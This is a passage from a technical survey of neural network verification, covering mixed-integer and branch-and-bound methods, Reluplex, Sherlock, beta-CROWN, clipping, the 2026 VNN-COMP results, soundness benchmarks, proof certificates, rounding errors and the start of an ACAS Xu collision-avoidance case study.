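An M that is too large leaves the answer correct but slows the search. The solver first lets each s take any value from 0 to 1, then tries s = 0 and s = 1 separately where the result is a fraction. With the limits l and u, the first step allows exactly the triangle from the previous section, but with M it allows outputs as high as (z + M)/2. For the third neuron of the example network, M = 2 is large enough and gives a first upper bound of 3.5 on the network's output, while M = 1,000 gives 1,500.5. Large constants also magnify rounding errors. If a solver accepts s = 0.00001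 as zero and M is a million, a neuron that should be off can output 10.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. With separate limits l and u, their program took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they replaced both limits with the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds, and the number of cases the solver examined rose from about 2 to 1,279. Most of the extra time went into computing the limits, because loose constraints in one layer loosen the limits in the next.

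Exact computation is harder for deeper networks. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), Plate, Hahn and colleagues trained 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers on three known functions of two inputs, then used Gurobi to find each network's minimum. Bounds from interval arithmetic typically grew exponentially with depth. Computing the bounds with linear programs instead roughly halved them and, on the networks that Gurobi solved both ways, cut solving time by 43%. It hardly increased the number of networks solved within the 300-second limit.

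Even perfect limits leave a gap when a neuron has several inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs from 0 to 1. At (1, 0) the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxed inequalities allow 0.25. An extended encoding closes this gap but adds variables, and according to Plate and colleagues, its developers found no significant gain in speed.

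### Reluplex and postponed cases

Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, delays deciding whether each ReLU is on or off for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, which starts from trial values for all variables and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would give for that input.

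Their worked example is a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x from 0 to 1. The question is whether its output can lie between 0.5 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs, so the solver raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
3. That ReLU's input is still 0, which breaks the rule a = max(0, z). The solver raises the input to 0.5.
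4. This requires x = 0.5, and the second ReLU's input becomes −0.5. Its output of 0 is already correct, so x = 0.5 is a witness.

The solver never had to consider the on and off cases separately. It splits a ReLU into these two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on every variable during the search, and a ReLU whose lower limit rises above zero must be on. Katz and colleagues found that after the solver had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits often settled all the rest. When two limits contradict each other, the solver identifies the split that caused the conflict and can undo several later splits at once.

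On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, Reluplex's deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property. Even so, Reluplex made 1.5 million splits to prove one property on 41 networks, and ran for an average of 2.7 hours per network.

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with Gurobi on eight simple threshold questions about two of these networks. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi solved three in a second each but did not solve the other five within four hours. According to its logs, those five were the only ones that required splitting.

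### Sherlock, step by step

Dutta and colleagues built Sherlock to compute a range directly. A single mixed-integer program could do this, but they considered it too expensive, so Sherlock uses cheap local search for most of the climb and calls the solver only to escape from a peak or to finish the proof. For the maximum, with tolerance δ, it works as follows:

1. Pick a starting input in the input set.
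2. Compute the gradient there and the linear inequalities that describe the current activation region. Solve a linear program for the best input in that region, and repeat from the new input until the output stops rising. Call the result v.
3. Have the mixed-integer solver look for any input with an output of at least v + δ.
4. If the solver finds one, return to step 2 from that input. If it proves that none exists, report u = v + δ.

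On the example network with δ = 0.1, suppose the search starts at x = 0.5. The linear program moves to x = 1, where the output is 1, and the next region has no higher output. The solver then looks for an input with an output of at least 1.1 and returns, say, x = 2.6, where the output is 1.2. The linear program for that region moves to x = 3, where the output is 2. No input gives an output of 2.1 or more, so Sherlock reports 2.1.

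The proof that u is within δ of the true maximum F* has two parts. First, the procedure stops, because the output rises by at least δ before each return to step 2 and can never exceed F*. If the first output is v₀, the procedure returns at most (F* − v₀)/δ times, rounded up. In the example that limit is 15, and the run returned once. Second, the final answer is correct. The last value v is the output at an actual input, so v ≤ F*. The solver has shown that no output reaches v + δ, so F* < v + δ = u. Therefore u − δ ≤ F* < u. For the minimum, Sherlock runs the same procedure with the signs reversed.

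The argument relies on the solver's final "none exists", which is usually the most expensive answer because it covers the whole input set.

### Sherlock's results in 2017

Dutta and colleagues generated 100 random networks for each of several shapes, with every input between −1 and 1, and gave each tool 20 minutes per network. Sherlock used δ = 0.001. For Reluplex, they ran the bisection from the first section down to a tolerance of 0.01. These are some of the results:

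| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Non-zero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 5% | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 91 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The share of non-zero weights matters as much as the network's size. In the second row, each of a neuron's ten possible incoming connections exists with probability 5%, so about 60% of the neurons receive no input and are constant. Sherlock solved those networks in a hundredth of a second on average, but it solved none of the networks with 250 neurons and half the weights non-zero.

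The comparison is somewhat unfair to Reluplex, although the looser tolerance favoured it. Bisection requires Reluplex to prove several "no" answers, whereas Sherlock needs only one for each end of the range. Reluplex was also a prototype built on an open-source linear programming library, while Sherlock used Gurobi. Many Reluplex runs ended in a solver error before the time limit. Reluplex still solved ten networks that Sherlock did not.

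These results seem to conflict with the Gurobi test by Katz and colleagues. Tjeng and colleagues also found their mixed-integer program roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on digit classifiers, though they took Reluplex's times from an earlier paper. The networks differ, and the limits in the encoding probably explain part of the rest, since they greatly affected the running time in Tjeng and colleagues' test.

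Sherlock did better on trained networks. On six networks trained to imitate known functions of two inputs, it found every range in under ten minutes, while Reluplex finished two of the six within an hour. The largest of the six had 1,500 neurons, six times as many as the random networks on which Sherlock failed. But the random networks had ten inputs rather than two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of fewer inputs.

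Sherlock also computed the controller range of [−2.68772, 3.00263] and the digit scores given in the first section. Dutta and colleagues trained the controller network to copy a conventional controller. The network had three inputs, each ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, and hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons. The digit classifier had 784 inputs, but only 50 of them could vary, and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons.

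### Branch and bound

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that several earlier verifiers are versions of one procedure, branch and bound. To find a maximum, the program keeps a list of cases, each with an upper bound, and the highest output observed so far. It picks a case, splits it into smaller ones and computes a new upper bound for each. It discards any case whose upper bound does not exceed the highest observed output. It stops when the highest remaining upper bound is within a chosen tolerance of the highest observed output.

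One split settles the example network. Over the whole input set, from 0 to 4, the linear program gives [−3, 3.5]. Now split at x = 2 and recompute every neuron's limits in each half:

- From 0 to 2, the third and fourth neurons are off. Only the second is unstable, with limits −1 and 1 and the chord 0.5x. The output is therefore at most x − 2 max(0, x−1), which peaks at 1, and at least x − 2 · 0.5x = 0. The bound is [0, 1].
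- From 2 to 4, the first three neurons are on and add up to 2x − 4. Only the fourth is unstable, with the chord 0.5(x − 2). The output is at most 2x − 4 − 4 max(0, x−3), which peaks at 2, and at least 2x − 4 − 2(x − 2) = 0. The bound is [0, 2].

The two bounds prove that every output lies in [0, 2]. Both are exact because the network reaches the ends of this interval at x = 0 and x = 3.

The split at x = 2 also separates the third neuron's two states. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, splitting the input at a kink and splitting a neuron are the same thing. The choice of neuron matters:

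| Split | Outer bound from the two halves |
|---|---|
| None | [−3, 3.5] |
| Second neuron, at x = 1 | [−1.33, 3] |
| Third neuron, at x = 2 | [0, 2] |
| Fourth neuron, at x = 3 | [−0.67, 2] |

Splitting a poorly chosen neuron requires another round of splitting, and in a large network these rounds multiply. Verifiers therefore estimate which neuron's relaxation loosens the final bound most and split that neuron first.

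Splitting input ranges works poorly when a network has many inputs. Halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for an image with 784 pixels, and halving a single pixel's range barely changes the bound. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives this as the reason to split neurons instead, since fixing a neuron's state removes its relaxation error completely. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting on ReLUs worked on image networks where earlier methods often failed. But with only a few inputs, halving the range of one can tighten the limits of every neuron at once. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.

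### Fast bounds with splits on graphics processors

Older branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every case. *Fast and Complete* (2020) replaced the linear programs with bound propagation, which runs on graphics processors and can bound many cases in parallel. Each bound is usually looser, so the search needs more cases, but it handles them much faster.

Plain bound propagation has a weakness here. It takes the highest or lowest value of a line over the whole input box and can't fully use the condition that defines a case. Take the case in which the example network's third neuron is off, which means x ≤ 2, and suppose the program keeps the limits it computed for the whole input set. The chords of the second and fourth neurons are then 0.75x and 0.25x, so the output is at least

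x − 2 · 0.75x − 4 · 0.25x = −1.5x.

Over the box from 0 to 4, this line reaches its lowest value, −6, at x = 4, but that point is outside the case.

Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this with one extra number, β, for each split neuron. Because x − 2 is never positive in this case, adding β(x − 2) to the line, for any β ≥ 0, can only lower it there, so it remains a valid lower bound. With β = 1.5, the sum is

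−1.5x + 1.5(x − 2) = −3

for every x, and the lower bound improves from −6 to −3. This is also what a linear program with the same limits would give. In a real network the program searches for good values of every β by gradient ascent, and as with the slopes α, it can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with these bounds ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than with linear programs.

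The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after the two sets of numbers. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines them with cutting planes and has a version of branch and bound for activation functions other than ReLU. For smaller networks, it can use a mixed-integer solver, replacing the large M with limits from bound propagation.

### Clip-and-Verify

In the case above, the true minimum is 0, so a bound of −3 is still loose. The rest of the error comes from the hidden neurons' limits, which the program computed for x from 0 to 4, although this case only includes x from 0 to 2. Recomputing every hidden neuron's limits for every case would take too long on a large network, so verifiers commonly computed them once at the start and reused them.

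*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates the limits quickly. Bound propagation has already produced a linear formula in the inputs for each neuron's limits, and the conditions that define a case are also linear in the inputs, at least approximately. Its simpler method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest one that contains every input a given condition allows, then evaluates the saved formulas on the smaller box. In the example, it cuts the box to [0, 2]. The second neuron's chord drops to 0.5x, the fourth neuron is off, and the lower bound becomes x − x = 0, which is exact. On a network with three hidden layers, this kind of update took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation.

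Complete clipping uses the conditions directly instead of fitting a box around them. Suppose two inputs run from 0 to 1 and a case requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. Relaxed clipping reduces each input's range to 0 to 0.5, which gives a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ an upper limit of 1. Complete clipping finds the true limit of 0.5. With one condition, it optimises only one number, however many inputs there are.

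A failed proof can also supply a condition. Suppose we want to prove that the example network never exceeds 2.5, using the CROWN rule for slopes. The first upper line is 0.5x + 2, which reaches 4 at x = 4, so the proof fails. But the line stays at or below 2.5 up to x = 1, and the program can drop those inputs:

| Inputs left | Upper line | Inputs where the line is at most 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.5x + 2 | 0 to 1 |
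| 1 to 4 | x | 1 to 2.5 |
| 2.5 to 4 | 8 − 2x | 2.75 to 4 |
| 2.5 to 2.75 | 2x − 4 | all |

Four bounds complete the proof without a single split. Repeatedly halving the input set, with the same rule and no clipping, takes five.

In tests on established benchmarks, clipping always reduced the number of cases, but the saving in time was smaller and sometimes negative:

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Seconds without | Seconds with complete clipping |
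|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 169 |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 2,846 |

On the third benchmark, relaxed clipping worked better and took about 1,170 seconds. The number of properties proved rose only from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and did not change on the other two benchmarks, so the benefit on these three was mostly speed.

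On harder problems, clipping determined whether a proof finished at all. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tried to prove the stability of controllers for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, over large ranges of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days on both quadrotor tasks. With complete clipping, it finished the first in 22 hours and the second, which covers a larger region, in 29. Each proof still required checking more than a billion cases. For image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons instead of inputs, adding clipping to the cutting-plane method raised the number of properties proved from 121 to 131 on one benchmark, where at most 168 could be proved, and from 138 to 144 on another, where the maximum was 157.

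### Unstable neurons and running time

Only unstable neurons ever need a split, so U of them give at most 2^U cases. Tjeng and colleagues' measurements on digit classifiers, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, show how little the total number of neurons predicts:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Wrong digits ruled out by bounds alone | Mean seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for tight bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46 |
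| Small convolutional, trained for tight bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 |
| Two layers of 200 neurons, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 9 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500 neurons, trained with a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 312 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture and the same number of parameters, yet exact computation took almost 40 times as long for one as for the other. It also took nearly seven times as long for the network with 500 ReLUs as for the one with 48,064.

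The number of unstable neurons only partly explains the running times, which differ greatly between the first and last networks even though their counts are similar. Bounds alone ruled out most of the wrong digits for the first network and none for the last, so the solver had many more comparisons to make for the last. With 121 unstable neurons there could be up to 2¹²¹ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁶, but the solver examined an average of two. Tight bounds settled most images before any split.

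The computation needed to bound one case grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters when the program uses bound propagation. The number of cases usually matters more, because it can double with each additional unstable neuron. Engineers can reduce the number of cases during training. Plate and colleagues describe a 2019 method that penalises neurons whose lower and upper limits have opposite signs, which leaves more neurons stable and speeds up later proofs.

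A narrow input set can keep the proof fast even for a very large network. Tjeng and colleagues verified a colour-image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs in 15 seconds per image on average, for changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and only 0.31% of the images reached the time limit. The network misclassifies 73% of unaltered test images, however, so it is too inaccurate to deploy. A controller needs output limits that hold over its whole operating range, which is a much larger part of its input space than a few brightness levels around one photograph.

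## What competitions and checks of the verifiers show

Most of the timings in the previous section come from papers whose authors chose the networks, the hardware and the rival tools. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers under common rules every year since 2020. It shows fairly well which problems current tools can solve in a few minutes, but it can only partly check whether their proofs are correct.

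### Rules and scoring

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. For each instance, a tool has to decide whether any allowed input violates the property. Every tool reads the same files, with networks in the ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB, a language for constraints on inputs and outputs. The organisers run the tools on rented Amazon machines, and each team picks one of three equally priced options, two of which have a graphics processor. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally add up to at most six hours.

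A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, so a tool gains by guessing only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, the others score proportionally, and the final ranking adds up these scores. In 2026, NeuralSAT correctly answered 963 of 1,080 instances in a benchmark of sentence classifiers, which earned it 9,630 points. Its 86 wrong answers lost it 12,900, so it scored zero on that benchmark.

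Usually nobody knows the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to supply a witness, meaning an input that should break the property, and the organisers run the network on it. If the output breaks the property, every "holds" answer was wrong, and if it doesn't, the "violated" answer was wrong. If no tool produces a valid witness, "holds" counts as correct without any check of the proof.

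Even a witness can be hard to check, because machines round numbers differently. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found witnesses that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the search-based tool SobolBox went from 55 wrong answers to 437, because 382 of its "holds" answers now conflicted with a borderline witness.

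The 2026 rules require a witness to lie exactly inside the input set. If the network's output for the witness misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the witness doesn't count against tools that answered "holds", so contradictory answers can both receive points. On a benchmark of 50 instances about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 "holds" answers and PyRAT for 17 "violated" answers. The two tools must have contradicted each other at least once, because they received credit for 51 answers on 50 instances.

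### Results in 2026

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and Ladner and colleagues give these results for the 13 tools:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Share solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |
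| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 53% | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 61% | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 50% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 46% | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 17% | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 8% | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 instances of the smaller extended track. Vibecheck came second although its developers built it in only two months, using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Both tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

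The last column combines two kinds of error. A false "holds" result is dangerous because an unsafe network passes as safe, while an invalid witness is a false alarm. Agate's team attributes its invalid witnesses to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them.

The results for SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, show how much harder it is to prove a property than to find a violation. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many.

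The share of instances a verifier solves depends on which instances are chosen. Almost a third of the instances came from the sentence classifier benchmark, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without that benchmark, its share falls to 91%. Of the 209 instances it did not solve, 205 came from seven image benchmarks.

In 2025 the competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and SobolBox came seventh and last. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 regular instances that year and 3,164 in 2026, but the regular track had eight more benchmarks in 2026, so these totals don't measure progress.

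### Large networks and large input sets

The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, while vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters defeated it in 77 of 200 cases. These and three other benchmarks show how little the number of parameters says about difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Input set | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
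|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of a photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1 of 255 brightness levels | 123 of 200 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera shifts of about 0.01 mm or turns of about 0.00025 degrees | 99 of 100 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Every input from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
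| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state of a simulated control system within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |

The comparison between the first two rows is not quite fair. Tools had an average of 20 minutes for each VGGNet16 instance but only 100 seconds for each transformer instance. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simple bound could prove safe. Still, transformers are harder to bound for reasons unrelated to size. They multiply values that both depend on the input, and they use functions more complicated than the ReLU.

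None of these benchmarks combines a large network, many inputs and a wide range for each input. TLLVerifyBench and cersyve cover a whole operating range, as verifying a controller requires, but they have at most six inputs. The image benchmarks have thousands of inputs, but each input set usually contains only images very close to one picture.

Classifiers that are both accurate and easy to verify remain hard to train. For one 2026 benchmark, its proposer trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, and for one network 14% did. That network classified 85% of unaltered images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust on only 60%. The benchmark contains 60 of these cases, with difficult ones overrepresented, and α,β-CROWN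 solved 38.

### What the benchmarks leave out

α,β-CROWN's score of 94% applies to the competition's benchmarks and may not carry over to the networks that companies deploy. Researchers propose the benchmarks, often to test a particular method, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators. Teams can also tune their tools to individual benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as a goal for future years. However, designers can make a benchmark harder by removing the easy instances, so the overall bias could go either way.

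Many properties concern small changes to one picture from a test set, so a proof for 100 pictures covers 100 tiny boxes in the space of possible images. A new camera picture will almost certainly lie outside all of them, since sensor noise alone can change a pixel by more than one brightness level. The proofs show that the classifier is stable around the chosen pictures, which is useful for comparing networks, but they don't limit its behaviour on a new one. The networks can also be less accurate than a deployed product would have to be; the two vision transformers classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

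The competition's problems are also easier than computing an output range. The closest is TLLVerifyBench, where the task is to decide whether a network's single output can pass a randomly chosen threshold. Five tools solved all 32 instances, including SobolBox, which doesn't produce proofs. A random threshold is usually far from the true maximum, so a search or a loose bound may be enough to solve the instance. Finding the maximum by bisection eventually requires testing thresholds very close to it, where the bound has to be almost exact.

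The competition can also count an answer as correct without a proof. SobolBox, which relies on search, received credit for 204 "holds" answers in 2026. That is a good record for a search, but it depends on benchmarks in which hidden violations are rare.

### Planted counterexamples

Nobody knows the correct answers for the vision transformer benchmark, so the competition can accept wrong ones. In 2026, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. The competition accepted this under its rules because no tool found a violation, but the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all images for which a strong gradient search found one. ACT's answers may be right, but the competition provides no evidence that they are. Marabou had also reported a perfect result on this benchmark, in 2023. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this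 result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

To test verifiers against known answers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained networks to contain hidden errors. For a given input, they chose a nearby point at random and trained the network to misclassify it. They also trained the network to classify other nearby points correctly, using the points where a gradient search came closest to finding an error. Because these two goals conflict, they made the wrong class win at the planted point by only a tiny margin, and they kept the points from the last 300 rounds of search so that the network didn't become vulnerable to them again.

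The result resembles the narrow spike added to the example network in the first section. In two networks Zhou, Shen and colleagues examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly. They kept only errors that neither a search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each nor a second set of attacks found. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 such errors, mixed with ordinary instances so that developers can't assume that every property fails.

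Any "holds" answer on a planted instance is false. α,β-CROWN, in one of its settings, and NeuralSAT each gave ten such answers, all on networks that average neighbouring pixels. Both tools computed bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which was written for averaging windows that never overlap and returned wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false answers on other networks, and its developers suspect that the connection to the solver Gurobi caused them. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false answers.

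The shared library also weakens the usual method of checking verifiers against one another, because one bug in the library can cause α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to give the same wrong answer.

The competition has since added two benchmarks of this kind. The α,β-CROWN team proposed one, a version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances. Its own tool gave its only wrong answer of the regular track there, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. The other benchmark translates 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much like the constructions used to prove NP-hardness. Four tools solved all 100 instances, which have up to 100 variables, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one.

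These tests can reveal a bug but can't show that a tool has none. Developers can also compare bounds with sampled outputs, as ACT does. Any output outside a computed bound proves the bound wrong, but a wrong bound passes if no sampled output falls outside it.

### Certificates for "holds" answers

Anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the network once on the witness. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) made it possible to check "holds" answers too, by having the verifier write down its proof. The proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. For each final case, it lists multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints can't all be true.

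As an example, here is a certificate that the example network never outputs 2.5 or more on inputs from 0 to 4. Write a₂, a₃ and a₄ for the outputs of the second, third and fourth neurons, so that the network's output is y = x − 2a₂ + 3a₃ − 4a₄. The certificate splits on the third neuron:

- If it is off, then a₃ = 0 and x ≤ 2. Multiply a₂ ≥ 0 by 2 and a₄ ≥ 0 by 4, and use x ≤ 2 once. Together they give y ≤ 2.
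- If it is on, then a₃ = x − 2. Multiply each of a₂ ≥ x − 1, a₄ ≥ x − 3 and a₄ ≥ 0 by 2. Together they give y ≤ x − 2(x − 1) + 3(x − 2) − 2(x − 3) = 2.

Both cases contradict y ≥ 2.5. The checker goes through the tree, confirms that the splits are correct, and checks the contradiction in each final case, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes. It doesn't have to find the split or the multipliers.

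Isac and colleagues added this feature to Marabou and tested it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Producing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking one was usually much faster than the original verification. But a certificate must contain a proof for every final case. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a certificate depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A proof with a billion cases, like those for the drone controllers in the previous section, would have an enormous certificate.

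Certificates let users check a result without having to trust a large program written for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that proving such a program correct is usually impractical, but a checker can be simple enough to verify. Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, so it could make errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and is written in Imandra, a programming language that also supports proofs about programs.

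The competition doesn't yet require certificates for "holds" answers, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until then, a user who needs a reliable bound could run two verifiers that share no code. This is weaker than a checked proof, but it would have caught the error in auto_LiRPA.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a flawless certificate usually covers the network as computed in exact arithmetic, not the deployed program, which rounds after almost every operation. With rounding, the result of a sum depends on how many digits the computer keeps and the order in which it adds the terms.

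Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but not 16,777,217. Szász and colleagues use this number to show the effect of precision, and reordering the sum shows the effect of order as well:

| Calculation | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

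A neuron may add hundreds of numbers, and a graphics processor adds many of them in parallel, in an order that can vary between machines and between runs. Szász and colleagues found that none of the verifiers they tested guarantees bounds that hold for every deployed version of a network.

Rounding can also break assumptions about individual functions. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises, so a verifier can bound it by evaluating it at the lower and upper limits of x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes falls as x rises, so an input between the limits can give an output slightly outside the bound. ReLU avoids this problem because it involves no rounding.

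Rounding errors are small in most networks, and a standard formula bounds the error in each neuron's sum. If a neuron adds n products in single precision, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values. This holds for any order of addition, provided that no number is too large or too small for the format. For 200 products whose absolute values add up to 50, the bound is about 0.0006. Later layers can magnify the error and add their own. The controller in the first section had a proven upper bound of 3.00263, which is almost 0.1 below an actuator limit of 3.1. That margin is probably enough, but proving it requires a bound on the rounding error of the whole network.

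*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) develops such a bound for classifiers. The usual certificate uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the difference between two scores can change. In exact arithmetic, if the winning score leads by more than L × ε, no input within distance ε can reverse the order. L is usually an overestimate, so the certificate might have enough slack to cover rounding errors as well.

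Murray tested this on a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. On three ordinary image classifiers running in single precision, a search found pairs of inputs that the network classifies differently although the certifier had guaranteed the same class. The distances were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. With 16-bit numbers, which take less memory, the distances rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the distances normally used for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, the search found no false certificates among the test images. When Murray deliberately altered the networks' weights, the search found false certificates for between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certified images. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

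To solve this, Murray requires the lead to exceed L × ε plus a separate allowance for rounding, which covers every input within distance ε. A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't be enough, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates and still processed each input in milliseconds. It lost few valid certificates to the allowance except on the colour-image classifier, where measurements taken before deployment recovered most of them. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof.

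Some general verifiers also account for rounding. PyRAT's developers say its bounds cover rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. Murray compared the new certifier with ERAN, an older verifier that allows for rounding in deployed networks. In single precision, this allowance was so large that ERAN lost most of its certificates on most of the networks.

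## A case study of aircraft collision avoidance networks

So far, the ACAS Xu networks have served as a benchmark for search tools and verifiers. Researchers have also tested whether aircraft guided by these networks collide, which allows a direct comparison between bounds on a network's output and the safety of the aircraft it guides.

### A table and its compressed version

A collision avoidance system is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, how to avoid it. Large airliners carry TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a large numeric table instead (Katz, Moss et al., *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). For each situation, the table gives a score for every possible advisory, and the system picks the one with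 the lowest score.

Engineers compute these costs backwards from the moment of collision. A collision has a very high cost, and an advisory has a small one to discourage needless alerts. For each situation one step before a possible collision, a program averages over what the two aircraft might do next and records the expected cost of each advisory. It then uses those costs to calculate the costs one step earlier, and so on.

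ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its table for horizontal manoeuvres has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn required), weak left and weak right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right turns (3 degrees per second).

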